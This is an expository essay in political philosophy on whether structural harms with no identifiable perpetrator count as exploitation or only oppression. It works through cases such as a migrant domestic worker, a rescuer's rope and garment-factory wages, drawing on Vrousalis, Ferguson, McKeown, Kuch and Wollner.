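# Whether a harm with no identifiable perpetrator can be exploitation, or only oppression

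## What exploitation and oppression mean

Exploitation and oppression are two of the main charges against unjust economic and social arrangements. They often go together, but they are not the same. An employer who pays far less than a fair wage to a worker who is desperate for money exploits her, because he gains from her need. A man who has had no job for years, in a society whose rules shut people like him out of work he could do, also has a complaint, possibly a graver one. But nobody gains from him, so it would be strange to say that somebody exploits him. Many philosophers would call him oppressed instead.

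Many harms don't fit clearly into either category. Wages stay low across an industry because each firm has to match its rivals, or rents rise until some tenants have nowhere to go. Some people clearly gain, but it is hard to identify anyone who did the harm. Whether such a harm can be exploitation, or only oppression, depends on how markets and institutions work and, to a large degree, on what the two words mean.

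To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them for one's own gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives nearly this definition, which most philosophers accept, and sets aside the harmless sense in which a chess player exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, sets three conditions for A to exploit B: A must benefit, the benefit must come from a social relationship with B, and A must gain it by taking advantage of B. If A gets no benefit, A has at most tried to exploit B, and if A benefits from dealing with B without taking advantage of B, they have only done business. Some wrongful gains are not exploitation either, as when a robber takes a purse at gunpoint.

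Suppose a sweatshop owner drives his workers ruthlessly, but the goods turn out to be worthless. Philosophers have not settled whether he has exploited them or only meant to. They largely agree, however, that an exploiter who gains an unfair benefit and then suffers a larger, unforeseen loss has still exploited someone.

### Two ways to measure a loss

Exploitation sometimes leaves its victims worse off than if they had never met the exploiter, as slavery and coercive sex trafficking do. But it can also benefit them. In a common example from the literature, a passer-by sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert. The seller profits, and the hiker keeps her life, which she values more than the money. Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation, and it interests them more than the harmful kind because it is harder to say what is wrong with it.

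Whether the hiker has lost anything depends on the baseline, the situation with which her outcome is compared. She is far better off than if there had been no deal, because she would have died without the water. But in a fair deal she would have got the water at a reasonable price, and against that baseline she has lost most of $1,000 and the seller has gained at her expense.

In a similar case from Vrousalis, two people live off common land and earn 5 units each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other on a sweatshop contract. The worker does all the work, and they could have shared the proceeds equally.

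| Situation | Owner | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Common land, before the enclosure | 5 | 5 |
| Enclosure with the sweatshop contract | 100 | 6 |
| Enclosure with equal shares | 53 | 53 |

The worker under the sweatshop contract is better off by 1 compared with the first row and worse off by 47 compared with the last. Vrousalis concludes that harm, as people usually measure it, is not necessary for exploitation. One could move the baseline to the last row, but only by appealing to a further standard, such as fairness, rights or freedom from domination. This seems right, and it means that "her loss was his gain" cannot by itself explain why a deal was unfair, because one has to know what a fair deal would have been to identify the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the choice of baseline as a minor matter, on the ground that the moral verdict is the same either way. That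 is true for the sale of a bottle of water, but the choice matters much more when judging the rules of a whole economy, because people disagree about what the fair alternative is.

An equal split of the benefits cannot be the test of a fair deal, because by that test the hiker exploits the seller. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 percent of the value that the sale creates, and he gets 0.1 percent. Alan Wertheimer proposed instead that a non-exploitative price is the one that the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side is ignorant or under undue pressure. John Locke had held a similar view in the seventeenth century. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100.

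On Hillel Steiner's account, exploitation happens when an earlier injustice leads one side to gain more, and the other less, than they otherwise would have. A wage of $2 an hour is exploitative if the worker has to accept it because someone unjustly took away her alternatives, but not if she has to accept it merely because she has few marketable skills. An employer can therefore exploit a worker by benefiting from an injustice that other people committed, perhaps long ago.

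### Oppression and domination

A group is oppressed when agents or social arrangements unjustly and systematically hold it down, whether or not anyone gains from it. The word "oppression" used to suggest a tyrant, but Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, describes how the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s broadened it to cover the effects of ordinary norms, habits and market processes in societies where people mean well. In this sense, a group can be oppressed without another group oppressing it. Many of the people who keep the arrangement going are, in Young's words, "simply doing their jobs or living their lives".

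The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes exploitation from oppression by whether the wrongdoer gains. An oppressor deprives people of freedoms or opportunities to which they have a right. If the oppressor profits, as a slaveholder does, the same conduct is both oppression and exploitation. If the oppressor gains nothing, the conduct is wrong but not exploitative. The entry illustrates this with two complaints from medicine. When senior staff insult and belittle medical students, it is abuse rather than exploitation, because nobody gains from it in any normal sense. Making interns work long hours for low pay looks like exploitation, because hospitals or patients plausibly do gain. Similarly, an employer who rejects someone purely because of race seriously wrongs that person without getting anything from them.

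Some philosophers deny that oppression can occur without a beneficiary. Cudd (1994), in *Oppression by Choice*, gives oppression four necessary features: a harm, a group that suffers it, some coercion, and someone who benefits or thinks they do. She argues that social rewards are partly fixed in supply, so keeping Black applicants out of some jobs leaves more of those jobs for white applicants. Young also holds that every oppressed group has a privileged counterpart. These views conflict less with the encyclopedia's contrast than they seem to, because the white applicant gains from the Black applicant's absence, not from anything that applicant does or hands over. Such a gain may be enough for privilege but not for exploitation.

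On some accounts, exploitation is a kind of oppression, so the same harm can be both. Young lists it as one of five forms of oppression. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Oppression* (2017), lecture notes by the philosopher Sally Haslanger, describes sweatshops as oppressive because the owners exploit the workers, who have no reasonable way out. Khader, in *Why is Oppression Wrong?*, also counts exploitation as oppression when it is understood in the Marxist sense, where one class systematically benefits from the subjection of another. She notes, however, that many other writers take one-off dealings between individuals as the central cases of exploitation.

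The one-off cases show that exploitation and oppression only partly overlap. The lost hiker belongs to no oppressed group. Cudd's example is a white, upper-middle-class college basketball player whose university profits from him under rules that restrict what athletes may earn. Cudd thinks he is exploited but finds it implausible to call him oppressed. "Only oppression" does not mean a milder harm, since the basketball player has a fair grievance but few people would exchange it for that of the man whom the rules shut out of work.

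Domination means being subject to a power over one's choices that is not properly checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports broad agreement that such power can dominate even when nobody is using it. For example, an enslaved person with a kind owner is still at the owner's mercy. The owner need not profit either, so domination, like oppression, can exist without exploitation.

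Philosophers disagree about whether a dominator has to be an agent. Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that it does, and that social structures give people power over others but do not themselves dominate. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan argue that norms which deny some people equal standing can dominate them directly, even if they have avoided every particular master. One modern example in the entry is a warehouse where an algorithm sets workloads and cuts the hours of slow workers, who have no one to appeal to. Justice Everywhere's *The Capitalist Cage* points out that a person's power over others may be unjust even if the person is not to blame for having it.

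### Four meanings of "no identifiable perpetrator"

A perpetrator is an agent who does a wrong and can be held responsible for it. A beneficiary is anyone who gains from a harm, whether or not they helped cause it. People who say that a harm has no identifiable perpetrator may mean any of four situations, and these affect the charge of exploitation very differently.

Sometimes a wrongdoer exists but nobody knows who it is. For example, a labour contractor might hire migrant workers under a false name, pay them a pittance and disappear. The contractor has still exploited the workers, though being unable to identify the contractor may ruin their chances of compensation.

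In other cases no investigation would identify a culprit, because many people contributed to the harm and no single contribution was decisive. These are cases of structural injustice, which comes from the combined effect of many people's actions within social rules, often without individual wrongdoing. Browne and McKeown take different views of it in their own chapters of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). Browne suggests that its defining feature could be that it can't be traced to anyone, so that looking for someone at fault is the wrong response. McKeown is more suspicious, because some contributors have far more power than the rest and may foresee the result and fail to prevent it, or even keep it going because they profit. McKeown doubts that there are any cases in which nobody could have foreseen or remedied the injustice, though climate change may be one. At the least, the fact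 that everyone contributed does not show that nobody is to blame.

A third possibility is that the people who gain are easy to find but did nothing wrong. In Khader's example, men benefit from a division of labour that leaves women with most of the unpaid care work, but they do not impose it. Cudd would not call a conscientious person an "oppressor" for keeping up a custom they had no reasonable chance of knowing was harmful, because the word implies moral responsibility. Exploitation may not require such responsibility. In *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, Steiner (2017) argues that if exploitation is a form of injustice, then people can exploit without intending to. If so, the beneficiaries might have a good excuse and still be taking unfair advantage of someone, so their blamelessness would not rule out exploitation.

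In some harms no agent takes anything, either because nobody gains or because the rules deliver the gain without anyone taking it. The charges of exploitation and oppression differ most in these cases. Khader insists that a social structure can oppress people with no agent in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that institutions can make a group vulnerable to exploitation by other people, but calls it a different and "less plausible" claim that the institutions themselves gain, and so exploit. This objection is good as far as it goes, since it is hard to see what a set of property rules could gain from anybody. But it does not address the people living under the rules who profit from low wages or high rents, and who may have done nothing to bring about that profit. Defenders of structural exploitation, which lies in the rules and positions of a social system and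 not in particular dealings, think that such profit can be enough for exploitation. Their opponents think that unless someone takes something, there is only an unjust distribution.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Since gain, taking and blame can all come apart, it helps to ask about them one at a time:

1. Does anyone gain?
2. Does the gain come from those harmed?
3. Does an agent take it?
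4. Is anyone to blame?

The second question needs the most care. For there to be exploitation, the gain has to come from what the harmed people do, give or go without, measured against a baseline one is prepared to defend. It is not enough that one person gains while another loses. Vrousalis observes that the loser of a race cannot complain of exploitation, even if the winner cheated.

For the seller of water in the desert, the answer to all four questions is yes. For the jobless man, the first three answers are no, at least on the simple description of his case, and the fourth depends on whether anyone made or defended the rules that keep him out of work.

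Most cases worth arguing about give mixed answers. Many women in the United States once became schoolteachers because law and medicine would not admit them. Society gained, in one way, from the work of these unusually able teachers. But a school that hired the best applicant was hardly grabbing anything, and a parent who sent a child there was doing so even less. The people most plainly to blame were the gatekeepers of law and medicine, who were not the ones getting the good teachers. According to the encyclopedia, the discrimination "may have been exploitative, even if unintentionally so".

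## An underpaid domestic worker: exploitation with a known exploiter

Malmqvist and Szigeti (2019), in *Exploitation and Joint Action*, describe a case they call Migrant Worker. A woman leaves her country to escape poverty and has few ways to earn a living in her new one. An elderly man offers her domestic work. He tells her openly that he expects hard work for very modest pay, and she knows he can fire her at any time. She accepts because she has no better way to pay for food and rent, and he pays much less than he would for other domestic help.

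Malmqvist and Szigeti think there is a good case that the man exploits the woman, even though he has not lied to her, threatened her or made her poor, and she judges the job to be her best option. There is almost no chance of an income that she could reasonably turn down, and he makes use of that. He could have offered her more, but he doesn't need to, so he offers the deal that is best for himself.

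If they are right, the answer to all four questions is yes. The man gains, and his gain comes out of the wages she would get in a fair deal. He takes it by setting her pay, and he is to blame for that.

### What the man does wrong

Alan Wertheimer and Mikhail Valdman locate the wrong in the terms of the deal. Wertheimer would judge the woman's wage against the competitive market price. Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) appeals to a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an hour of a worker's labour is worth $10 to an employer, and she needs $2 an hour to subsist. If he pays her $3, he keeps $7 of the $8 that the deal creates. A lopsided split is not always unfair, as the sale of water in the desert showed, but this worker has no alternative.

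In his survey of the debate, Vrousalis doubts that market prices are a good test of exploitation. He imagines a society that pays women to raise babies, where women are abundant and men are scarce. The women work long hours, while the men work very little for high salaries. Markets are competitive, so no price is unfair by Wertheimer's standard, but the men still seem to exploit the women.

Other philosophers think that the man fails to respect the woman as a person. Allen Wood holds that using someone's vulnerability for one's own ends is degrading. Ruth Sample objects to taking advantage of an injustice that someone has suffered, or dealing with them in a way that neglects their basic needs. The terms of employment matter on these views too. Malmqvist and Szigeti point out that if the man drastically raised the wage and improved the conditions, the woman would have agreed even without being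 desperate, and he would no longer be taking advantage of her. Wood's view has difficulty accounting for people who make an honest living from other people's misfortunes. A rich surgeon profits from a patient's diseased liver, but surgeons do not normally exploit their patients.

The domination account is meant to avoid this difficulty. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment, in which one person profits by disrespectfully using power over another. The surgeon also has power over the patient, but uses it to help the patient get well. The elderly man alone decides whether the woman has a job, and he uses that power to get housework cheaply.

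Vrousalis argues against the fairness view with a rescue case. A passer-by finds a woman in a pit and could easily get her out, but will do so only if she pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. This looks like exploitation however she got there, even if she had turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits. Vrousalis concludes that exploitation does not depend on unfairness. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, replies with a version in which the passer-by asks a fair price. Exploitation is then hard to see, which suggests that people were objecting to the price in the original case. A possible answer in Vrousalis's survey is that even a fair price may be more than she can pay and so leave her at the rescuer's mercy. The dispute matters less for the domestic worker, since her employer both underpays her and controls her livelihood.

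Each account involves an agent who takes from the victim, but the agent is more essential to some accounts than to others. On the fairness view, the wrong lies in the terms, and a wage can be unfair whoever set it, so the agent may be only the party who collects the excess. Disrespect requires someone who treats the victim disrespectfully. Domination in Vrousalis's sense requires a person or group that holds power over the victim and takes advantage of it. The fairness view is therefore the easiest to extend to markets where nobody sets the price.

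### Being in danger and being in someone's power

Villagers who live near a volcano that erupts occasionally run a serious risk of losing their homes or their lives. One can describe this risk completely without mentioning anybody else. Vrousalis calls it absolute vulnerability. The villagers may need help, but living in a dangerous place does not by itself mean that anyone exploits them.

His case Deep Pit shows that inequality alone does not change this. Several people are stuck in a pit at different depths, and occasional mudslides are worse the deeper one is. The person at the bottom is in danger because of the depth and the mud, and would be in just as much danger if no one else were in the pit.

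Now suppose someone higher up has a rope and could easily throw it down. Whether the person below escapes the mudslides now depends on whether the rope's owner will help. Vrousalis calls this relational vulnerability. One person is relationally vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it.

If the owner of the rope just watches, he is callous, but he does not exploit the person below, because he gains nothing. He exploits her when he uses her need to get something out of her, for example by demanding years of cheap labour for the rope. Vrousalis adds that an exploiter need not be free to do otherwise, because one person can be forced to exploit another. Employers under pressure from competitors can therefore still be exploiters.

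The domestic worker's position is a little different, because she might find another household. If every household would pay her equally badly, it is not obvious that this particular man has power over her. Vrousalis answers a similar objection about capitalists and workers with a story about three weak thugs who can overpower their victim only together. One demands the victim's money, gets it and runs off without sharing it. He took the money himself, even though he relied on the power of the whole gang.

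The comparison works best for employers who act somewhat like a gang. Vrousalis assumes employers have common interests and some way of enforcing them, such as the state. Householders who have never met and who each look for the cheapest help fit this description less well.

### A son who shares the gain

In Migrant Worker, the same man takes the gain and keeps it. Malmqvist and Szigeti separate taking the gain from keeping it in three versions of the story that give him an adult son.

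In Fortunate Son, the father gives the money he has saved to his son, who lives elsewhere. The son has expensive habits and a modest income. He is surprised by the gift and has no idea how his father got the money.

In Exacting Son, the son repeatedly asks his father for money, and the father refuses because his household costs too much to run. "Lower your costs then! I don't care how," the son replies. The father hires the woman and gives the savings to his son, who accepts them knowing where they come from.

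In Son at Home, the son, who lives with his father, heard about the woman through a friend and suggested hiring her. He interprets because she does not speak the local language. He enjoys the clean house and the cooked meals. He has no say over her pay, but he makes it clear to his father and the woman that he wants the arrangement to continue.

| Case | What the son gains | Is he an exploiter? | What he owes the worker |
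|---|---|---|---|
| Fortunate Son | Money | No, and he is innocent | Arguably some redress, once he learns the truth |
| Exacting Son | Money | No, but he is to blame | The money he received, most likely paid to her |
| Son at Home | Housework and meals | Yes, together with his father | Redress, and an apology for what the two of them did |

The father exploits the woman in every version, since he hires her and sets her terms, and he owes her redress as the direct exploiter. He is not just carrying out his son's orders in any version, which would make the son the direct exploiter and the father his instrument.

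To explain why the son at home is an exploiter, Malmqvist and Szigeti use Michael Bratman's theory of shared agency, which distinguishes two friends taking a walk together from two strangers who happen to be side by side on a narrow path. People act together, on this theory, when they intend to do the thing jointly, adjust to each other, and are open with each other about all of this. The father and the son at home meet these conditions. The son relies on his father to bargain with the woman, and the father relies on his son to talk to her. If she wanted to leave for a better-paid job, the son would try to persuade her to stay. They need only intend to use her labour on terms so favourable to themselves, and neither has to think of this as exploitation. They also do not need to play equal parts. Two people have painted a house together even if one bought the brushes and scraped off the old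 paint and the other put on the new coat.

The exacting son wants money but has no plan for how his father should get it. He would accept his father spending less on food or giving up a costly weekend trip. He also doesn't set the woman's wage or conditions and can't dismiss her, so he is not an exploiter on any of the accounts of what his father does wrong. Malmqvist and Szigeti compare him to a gun shop employee who sells a weapon to someone he is fairly sure will use it to kill. The employee is to blame even if he does not share the killer's aim.

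The distinction between the two sons depends partly on what counts as acting together. On Christopher Kutz's looser theory, people act together if they contribute to an end they conceive of in overlapping ways, and the father and the exacting son could both be said to aim at getting the son more money. Malmqvist and Szigeti concede this but think that a person who wants the joint plan to succeed is still in a different moral position from one who merely contributes. This seems right for the two sons. Many companies that buy from sweatshops probably fall between them.

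The son at home is morally responsible for the harm, which is the least disputed reason for having to put it right. The fortunate son's duty has a weaker basis, because it seems to require something like the disputed "beneficiary pays" principle, on which someone who gains from a wrong can have a duty to repair it even if he did nothing. Being an exploiter also does not determine how much someone owes. The exacting son may have to make a larger sacrifice than the son at home, because he received money rather than meals and clean rooms.

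### Whether an exploiter has to know

Malmqvist and Szigeti use intention to decide which third parties are exploiters. As for the person who makes the deal, Vrousalis thinks they can be an exploiter without intending or knowing that it is unfair. He describes a poor man who has to sell his only valuable possession, an expensive coat, to buy food. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers a very low price, which the man accepts because his need is urgent. On Vrousalis's view, the buyer exploits him without knowing it, which fits Steiner's view that exploitation can be unintentional.

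Ferguson agrees that exploiters need not intend to gain unfairly. Suppose a retailer opens a shop in a region because the location is strategically important. He foresees that local conditions will let him pay his few employees an unfair wage, but the saving matters much less to him than the location. The underpayment is a side effect of his plan, but he is still to blame for it.

Even the buyer who knows nothing takes the coat and keeps the difference in price. Unintended exploitation may therefore be blameless, but someone still takes the gain, so it can't on its own show that exploitation is possible without an agent.

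Ferguson thinks that exploiters must meet some mental condition, because otherwise exploitation would be everywhere. His example is his bus to work, which costs $5 return. The trip's value to him changes with the weather and with whether he has a class to teach, so the price that would divide the benefit fairly changes too. Because the fare stays the same, either he or the bus company gets more than a fair share on most days. If unfair gain were enough for exploitation, one of them would be exploiting the other on those days. Accounts that appeal to past injustice, such as Steiner's, have the same problem. Steven Walt objected in 1984 that most property has an injustice somewhere in its history, so most unequal exchanges would be exploitative.

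This would make it pointless to single out sweatshops, and often impossible to tell who was exploiting whom and so whom to blame. Ferguson doubts that the difference is just one of degree, since sweatshops seem exploitative in a way that rag-picking does not, although rag-pickers are often even more vulnerable than sweatshop workers.

He considers requiring the exploiter to know that the deal is unfair, but this is too strict. Imagine a seller who believes that it is unfair to charge prices ending in odd numbers on Tuesdays, and who sells an apple for $151 on a Tuesday. The price is unfair, but his reason for thinking so is silly, so he does not really know it. He is to blame anyway. Even a belief that the deal is unfair is not necessary. Someone might think that exploitation is all about domination, believe that he is dominating his worker, and wrongly think that her wage is fair. Ferguson's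 final account therefore has two factors. One person exploits another if and only if:

1. he gains unfairly from her, and
2. he either believes that his gains from the deal wrong her, or is culpably unaware that they do.

Ferguson and the bus company may both suspect that one of them gains too much, but neither has any particular reason to think it is the one getting too much. The elderly man, by contrast, tells the woman openly how little he will pay for hard work, and he almost certainly sees why she accepts.

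On this account, a slave owner does not exploit the people he enslaves if he is not to blame for failing to know that slavery is wrong. He might, for example, have doubts about slavery and study the question honestly, but find only writing that defends it. Ferguson accepts this implication, though he says that such owners must have been extremely rare and that slavery wronged its victims in other ways too. The implication is hard to believe, because the enslaved people do the same unpaid work for the owner's benefit whatever he has read. Ferguson also acknowledges that Vrousalis's account largely avoids the problem of bus fares without a condition about knowledge, because it requires domination. His objection is strong against the view that unfair gain is enough for exploitation, but weaker as an argument that every exploiter must be blameworthy.

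### What the worker's consent changes

The domestic worker knew what she was agreeing to. Ferguson argues in a later paper, *Exploitation's grounding problem* (2024), that consent can remove the wrong of unfair terms. People may sell their labour at a fair price or give it away for nothing, so it would be strange if they could not sell it for something in between. Ferguson had an old smartwatch worth about $75 and thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20 before deciding to give it away. He was entitled to do that or to sell it at either price. Consent also makes it permissible to sell people things that tend to leave them worse off, such as cigarettes and lottery tickets. If so, unfairness can't be the whole explanation of why exploitation is wrong, and Ferguson calls this the grounding problem.

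An obvious difference between the watch and the housework is that Ferguson wanted his neighbour to have a bargain, while the worker would gladly take more pay. Ferguson replies that the other party often can't know whether a bargain is intended, so whether that party did wrong would be a matter of luck. This reply does not help the elderly man, who has no reason to think the worker is doing him a favour.

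The argument applies only to valid consent, and fraud, coercion and some kinds of pressure make consent invalid. Since the man neither deceives nor rushes the woman, the main question is whether he coerces her. On Ferguson's account, he coerces her if he gets her to agree by threatening something he has no right to do. If it would be wrong to leave her as she is, then threatening to do so to get cheap labour is coercion. But Ferguson thinks a general duty to make every mutually beneficial deal would be far too demanding. He concludes that many sweatshop contracts may be unfair without being wrong, and the same could be true of the domestic worker's contract.

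If employers do have such a duty, another awkward result is that a man who refuses to hire her at all seems to act worse than the employer who underpays her, because he carries out the threat that the employer only makes. Likewise, leaving someone to die in a pit is worse than overcharging her for a rope.

### Why it matters who takes

Malmqvist and Szigeti reject the simpler view that everyone who knowingly profits from the worker's low pay exploits her, because it hides what is distinctive about exploitation. The exacting son does wrong by pressing his father for money and accepting it, but that is a different wrong from using a woman's poverty to make her work for very little.

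Asking who takes from the worker does not excuse everyone else. A multinational that organises production together with a sweatshop may say that the contractor, not the company, employs the workers. If the two really act together, this defence is no better than the son at home saying that his father sets the domestic worker's wages.

It also gives the worker someone who owes her something in particular. She can demand redress from the father, and if he can't pay, from a son who helped him exploit her. She does not first have to show that everyone who gains from a wrong has a duty to repair it.

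These are good reasons to identify the exploiter when there is one, but they do not show that there always is one. Malmqvist and Szigeti mean their view to be compatible with structural accounts of exploitation. Ferguson also limits his 2024 argument to deals with an identifiable exploiter and victim. He says it does not "straightforwardly apply" to accounts of exploitation based on the distribution of value across a whole economy. Even if the domestic worker consented to the man's offer, she did not thereby consent to the rules that left her with so few other offers.

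## Garment factories and competition

Suppose a clothing brand pays a factory $5 for each shirt. Materials, power and rent cost the factory $3.60 a shirt, the workers get $1.20 and the owner keeps 20 cents. Suppose also that a fair wage, by whatever standard, would be $1.60 a shirt. The owner can't pay that for long, because he would lose 20 cents on every shirt. If he asked the brand for $5.40, it would move the order to a rival who still charges $5.

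Unlike the domestic worker's employer, who could have paid her more and still had a clean house, a factory owner who pays more loses the contract, and his workers lose their jobs. These factories are often in export processing zones, which governments set up to attract foreign manufacturers. McKeown reports in *Global Structural Exploitation* that 130 countries had such zones in 2006. The zones employed 66 million people in clothing and other industries, and 70 to 80 percent of these workers were women.

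Someone gains the 40 cents that the workers do not get, but it may not be the factory owner. If every factory paid the fair wage and charged $5.40, he would still keep 20 cents a shirt, as he does now. The brand saves 40 cents on each shirt, but if it has close competitors, it may have to pass the saving on to shoppers. (In practice, higher prices would also reduce sales, so the exact amounts would differ.) The owner sets the wage, but all of the missing money may go to people who have never heard of the factory.

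Whether the owner gains at the workers' expense depends on what his current position is compared with. He would lose money if he alone paid the fair wage, so compared with that case, he profits from underpaying them. But if all factories paid it, he would be no worse off than he is now, so he gains nothing relative to that case.

### How competition holds wages down

Kuch argues in *The market, competition, and structural exploitation* that markets not only allow exploitation but also encourage it and pressure people to engage in it. When suppliers compete for the same buyers, one supplier's success is mostly another's failure. Even a firm that is well ahead has reason to keep seeking an advantage, because its rivals are trying to catch up. A firm that falls too far behind goes out of business, and its owners and staff may lose their investments, livelihoods and standing. Suppliers therefore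 often have to aim for the highest profit they can make just to stay in business.

Under this pressure, sooner or later one supplier will probably cut wages or skimp on safety, and the others then have to match it or lose orders. A supplier who quits in disgust changes almost nothing, because others quickly take over the business. Max Weber called this kind of pressure "masterless slavery". Kuch contrasts it with bribery in medicine, where a doctor who takes bribes does wrong but puts no pressure on other doctors to take them.

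Competition also weakens people's scruples. In one of Kuch's examples, a supplier sees a rival selling meat at a strangely low price. The rival may have found a cheaper way to produce it, or may be mixing in rotten meat. The supplier can't tell which, but suspects rotten meat and starts mixing it in too. A garment manufacturer who loses an order to a very cheap factory could easily suspect that factory of locking its fire exits or not paying for overtime, and start doing the same.

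Kuch calls exploitation structural when three conditions hold: people exploit others significantly and often, the pattern comes from the rules and mechanisms of an institution, and the exploiters had some moral scruples when they entered it. The last condition rules out the explanation that greedy people happen to go into business. The factory owner meets it if he started out wanting only to cover his costs and treat his staff decently.

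Many economists think competition has the opposite effect. If a firm makes unusually large profits by overcharging customers, new firms enter the market and undercut it. Some economists have defined exploitation so that it cannot occur under perfect competition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan Robinson held in 1933 that an employer exploits workers by paying them less than the value that one more worker adds to production, a gap that perfect competition would close. The entry objects that a moral argument, not a definition, should settle whether competitive markets can exploit people.

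Kuch replies that competition can also set off a race to the bottom. One factory lowers its safety standards to save money and the rest follow, until none has an advantage and all the workers are in greater danger. The economists' argument seems to hold better for the brand than for the seamstress. Competition between factories stops them from overcharging the brand for shirts, but it would protect the seamstress only if factories competed as hard for workers as for orders. They have no reason to do that while plenty of people are waiting for a job.

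Kuch does not think that these pressures excuse exploiters. It may be reasonable to expect a supplier to accept a large loss of income and status, and even to live on social security, if the only alternative is to exploit people. This demand is harsher in a country without social security, and closing the factory would not help the workers. But the pressure on the owner does not change what he does to the workers. If Vrousalis is right that one person can be forced to exploit another, the owner may be exploiting them even if nobody could fairly ask him to stop.

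### Three accounts of structural exploitation

So far, competition has explained why the owner underpays his workers. Some philosophers think the exploitation itself is structural, though they mean different things by "structural".

*Structural Exploitation* (Zwolinski 2011) defines exploitation as structural when unjust background conditions of an exchange bring it about. Suppose the seamstresses accept $1.20 because the government jails union organisers, or because a landowner seized their families' farms. The exploitation would still be between them and the factory, but the injustice would explain how the factory could get their labour so cheaply.

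Zwolinski concludes that background injustice should play "fairly little" part in judging whether a sweatshop exploits its workers. He agrees that structural injustice matters, but does not think it usually makes sweatshops, or the multinationals that contract with them, specially responsible or at fault. He describes the usual economic defence of sweatshops, which is that they greatly benefit people in desperate need, who are often eager to take the jobs. Most other people and companies do nothing comparable for them. The same difficulty arose with the man who refuses to hire the domestic worker at all.

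In a note to the paper, Zwolinski discusses a harder case, in which a pimp forces a woman into prostitution. He would probably not bother if nobody were willing to hire her, so each client shares some responsibility for her situation. But once he has forced her, she may want clients, because he will treat her worse if she has none. A client can therefore help sustain an injustice even when turning her away would make things worse for her in the short run. Similarly, an order for cheap shirts may help sustain an injustice even when withholding it would make things worse for the workers in the short run.

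McKeown thinks looking at one deal at a time misses the main problem. She defines structural exploitation as the forced transfer of the productive powers of groups in a socially inferior position, to the advantage of groups in a superior one. She uses "productive powers" to include more than paid labour, such as the unpaid cooking and childcare that allow other household members to go to work. The definition doesn't specify which groups are in the inferior position, so it can cover women and racial minorities as well as the working class.

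She applies this to migrant domestic workers. The International Labour Organization counted 52.6 million domestic workers worldwide in 2010, 19 million more than in the mid-1990s. Asking whether each worker's employer takes unfair advantage of her would not explain why millions of women move from poor countries to rich ones to do this work. The same goes for the garment trade, where poor women's work benefits factory owners, brands and shoppers in richer countries, even if nobody planned it.

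McKeown does not claim that all exploitation is like this. She suspects that the word covers a family of related wrongs, with no single core, in intimate relationships, market deals and whole economies. She also counts structural exploitation as oppression, because it necessarily holds back the exploited group's self-development. So in her view, even if the garment trade oppresses women, that is no reason to stop calling it exploitation.

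Her definition explains well how a gain can come from the people who are harmed, but it treats groups as wholes. It places a shop assistant in a rich country who can afford only cheap shirts on the side that benefits, along with the brand's largest shareholder. The factory owner may come from the same village as the seamstresses. The definition is useful for criticising an economy, but it is not enough to decide what any of these people has done.

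The most radical account is in Wollner (2019), in *Anonymous exploitation*. Wollner rejects the standard picture, in which one individual exploits another through a particular transaction, and describes three ways in which exploitation can be anonymous:

- Non-individual exploitation involves a group agent, meaning a group that can decide and act as a unit. A clothing company that exploits its suppliers' workers would be an example.
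- Non-agential exploitation involves a group that cannot act as a unit, as the exploiter, the exploited or both. All the people who buy cheap shirts form such a group.
- Structural exploitation is exploitation by a structure.

Few people would object to the first kind, since a company can sign contracts, change its policy and pay compensation. The other two are more controversial. On Wollner's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a structure exploits by putting a person in a position where, to get the most revenue, "she has to take unfair advantage of others". The factory owner clearly fits this definition, since he has to underpay his workers even to stay in business. But it also seems to cover anyone with a strong bargaining position, such as the man selling water in the desert, who makes the most money by overcharging. A narrower definition, limited to positions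 in which people have to exploit others or be ruined, would separate the two cases.

*Exploitation and the social economy* (Ferguson and Vrousalis, 2019), which introduces the journal issue containing Wollner's paper, quotes two of his reasons for accepting anonymous exploitation. He argues that the concept allows "the proper ascription of responsibility and identification of remedies", and that it describes what people are actually resisting when they protest against exploitation.

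The garment trade gives some support to both. If kinder people took over all the factories in a district, but buyers, rivals and laws stayed the same, wages would probably return to about $1.20 a shirt or the factories would close. Replacing the owners would therefore be the wrong remedy, and it would be a mistake to blame the low wages on their characters. When seamstresses across the district strike, they may also be protesting less against their own employer than against a trade in which every employer pays about the same.

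Other recent work also criticises the focus on single deals. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures*, published online in *Philosophy & Social Criticism* in October 2025, works towards an account of what it calls systemic exploitation. It objects that applied philosophers have often defined exploitation so narrowly, as a feature of particular transactions, that structural injustice becomes irrelevant to its moral explanation. Gray (2020), in *Rethinking Micro-level Exploitation*, goes further in the case of employment. He argues that theories of exploitation as a wrong between individuals share commitments that conflict with taking exploitation seriously as a wrong, and that philosophers should look for a structural theory instead.

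### Creating a vulnerability and gaining from it

The main objection to the idea of structural exploitation is that institutions do not themselves gain from the people they make vulnerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that discussions of the subject sometimes confuse the sources of a vulnerability with those who benefit from it.

Suppose a flood destroys the farms around a town, and the women who worked on them go to the garment factory and accept whatever it pays. The flood made them vulnerable, but we would not say it exploited them. Rules of property and trade can also make people vulnerable, but because people make these rules and can change them, the rules can be unjust.

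| | Helps to create the workers' vulnerability? | Gains from their low pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Yes | No |
| Rules of property and trade | Yes | No |
| Factory owner | Usually very little | Yes or no, depending on the baseline |
| Brand | Sometimes | Yes, unless it passes on the whole saving |
| Shoppers | Very little | Yes, if the brand passes the saving on |

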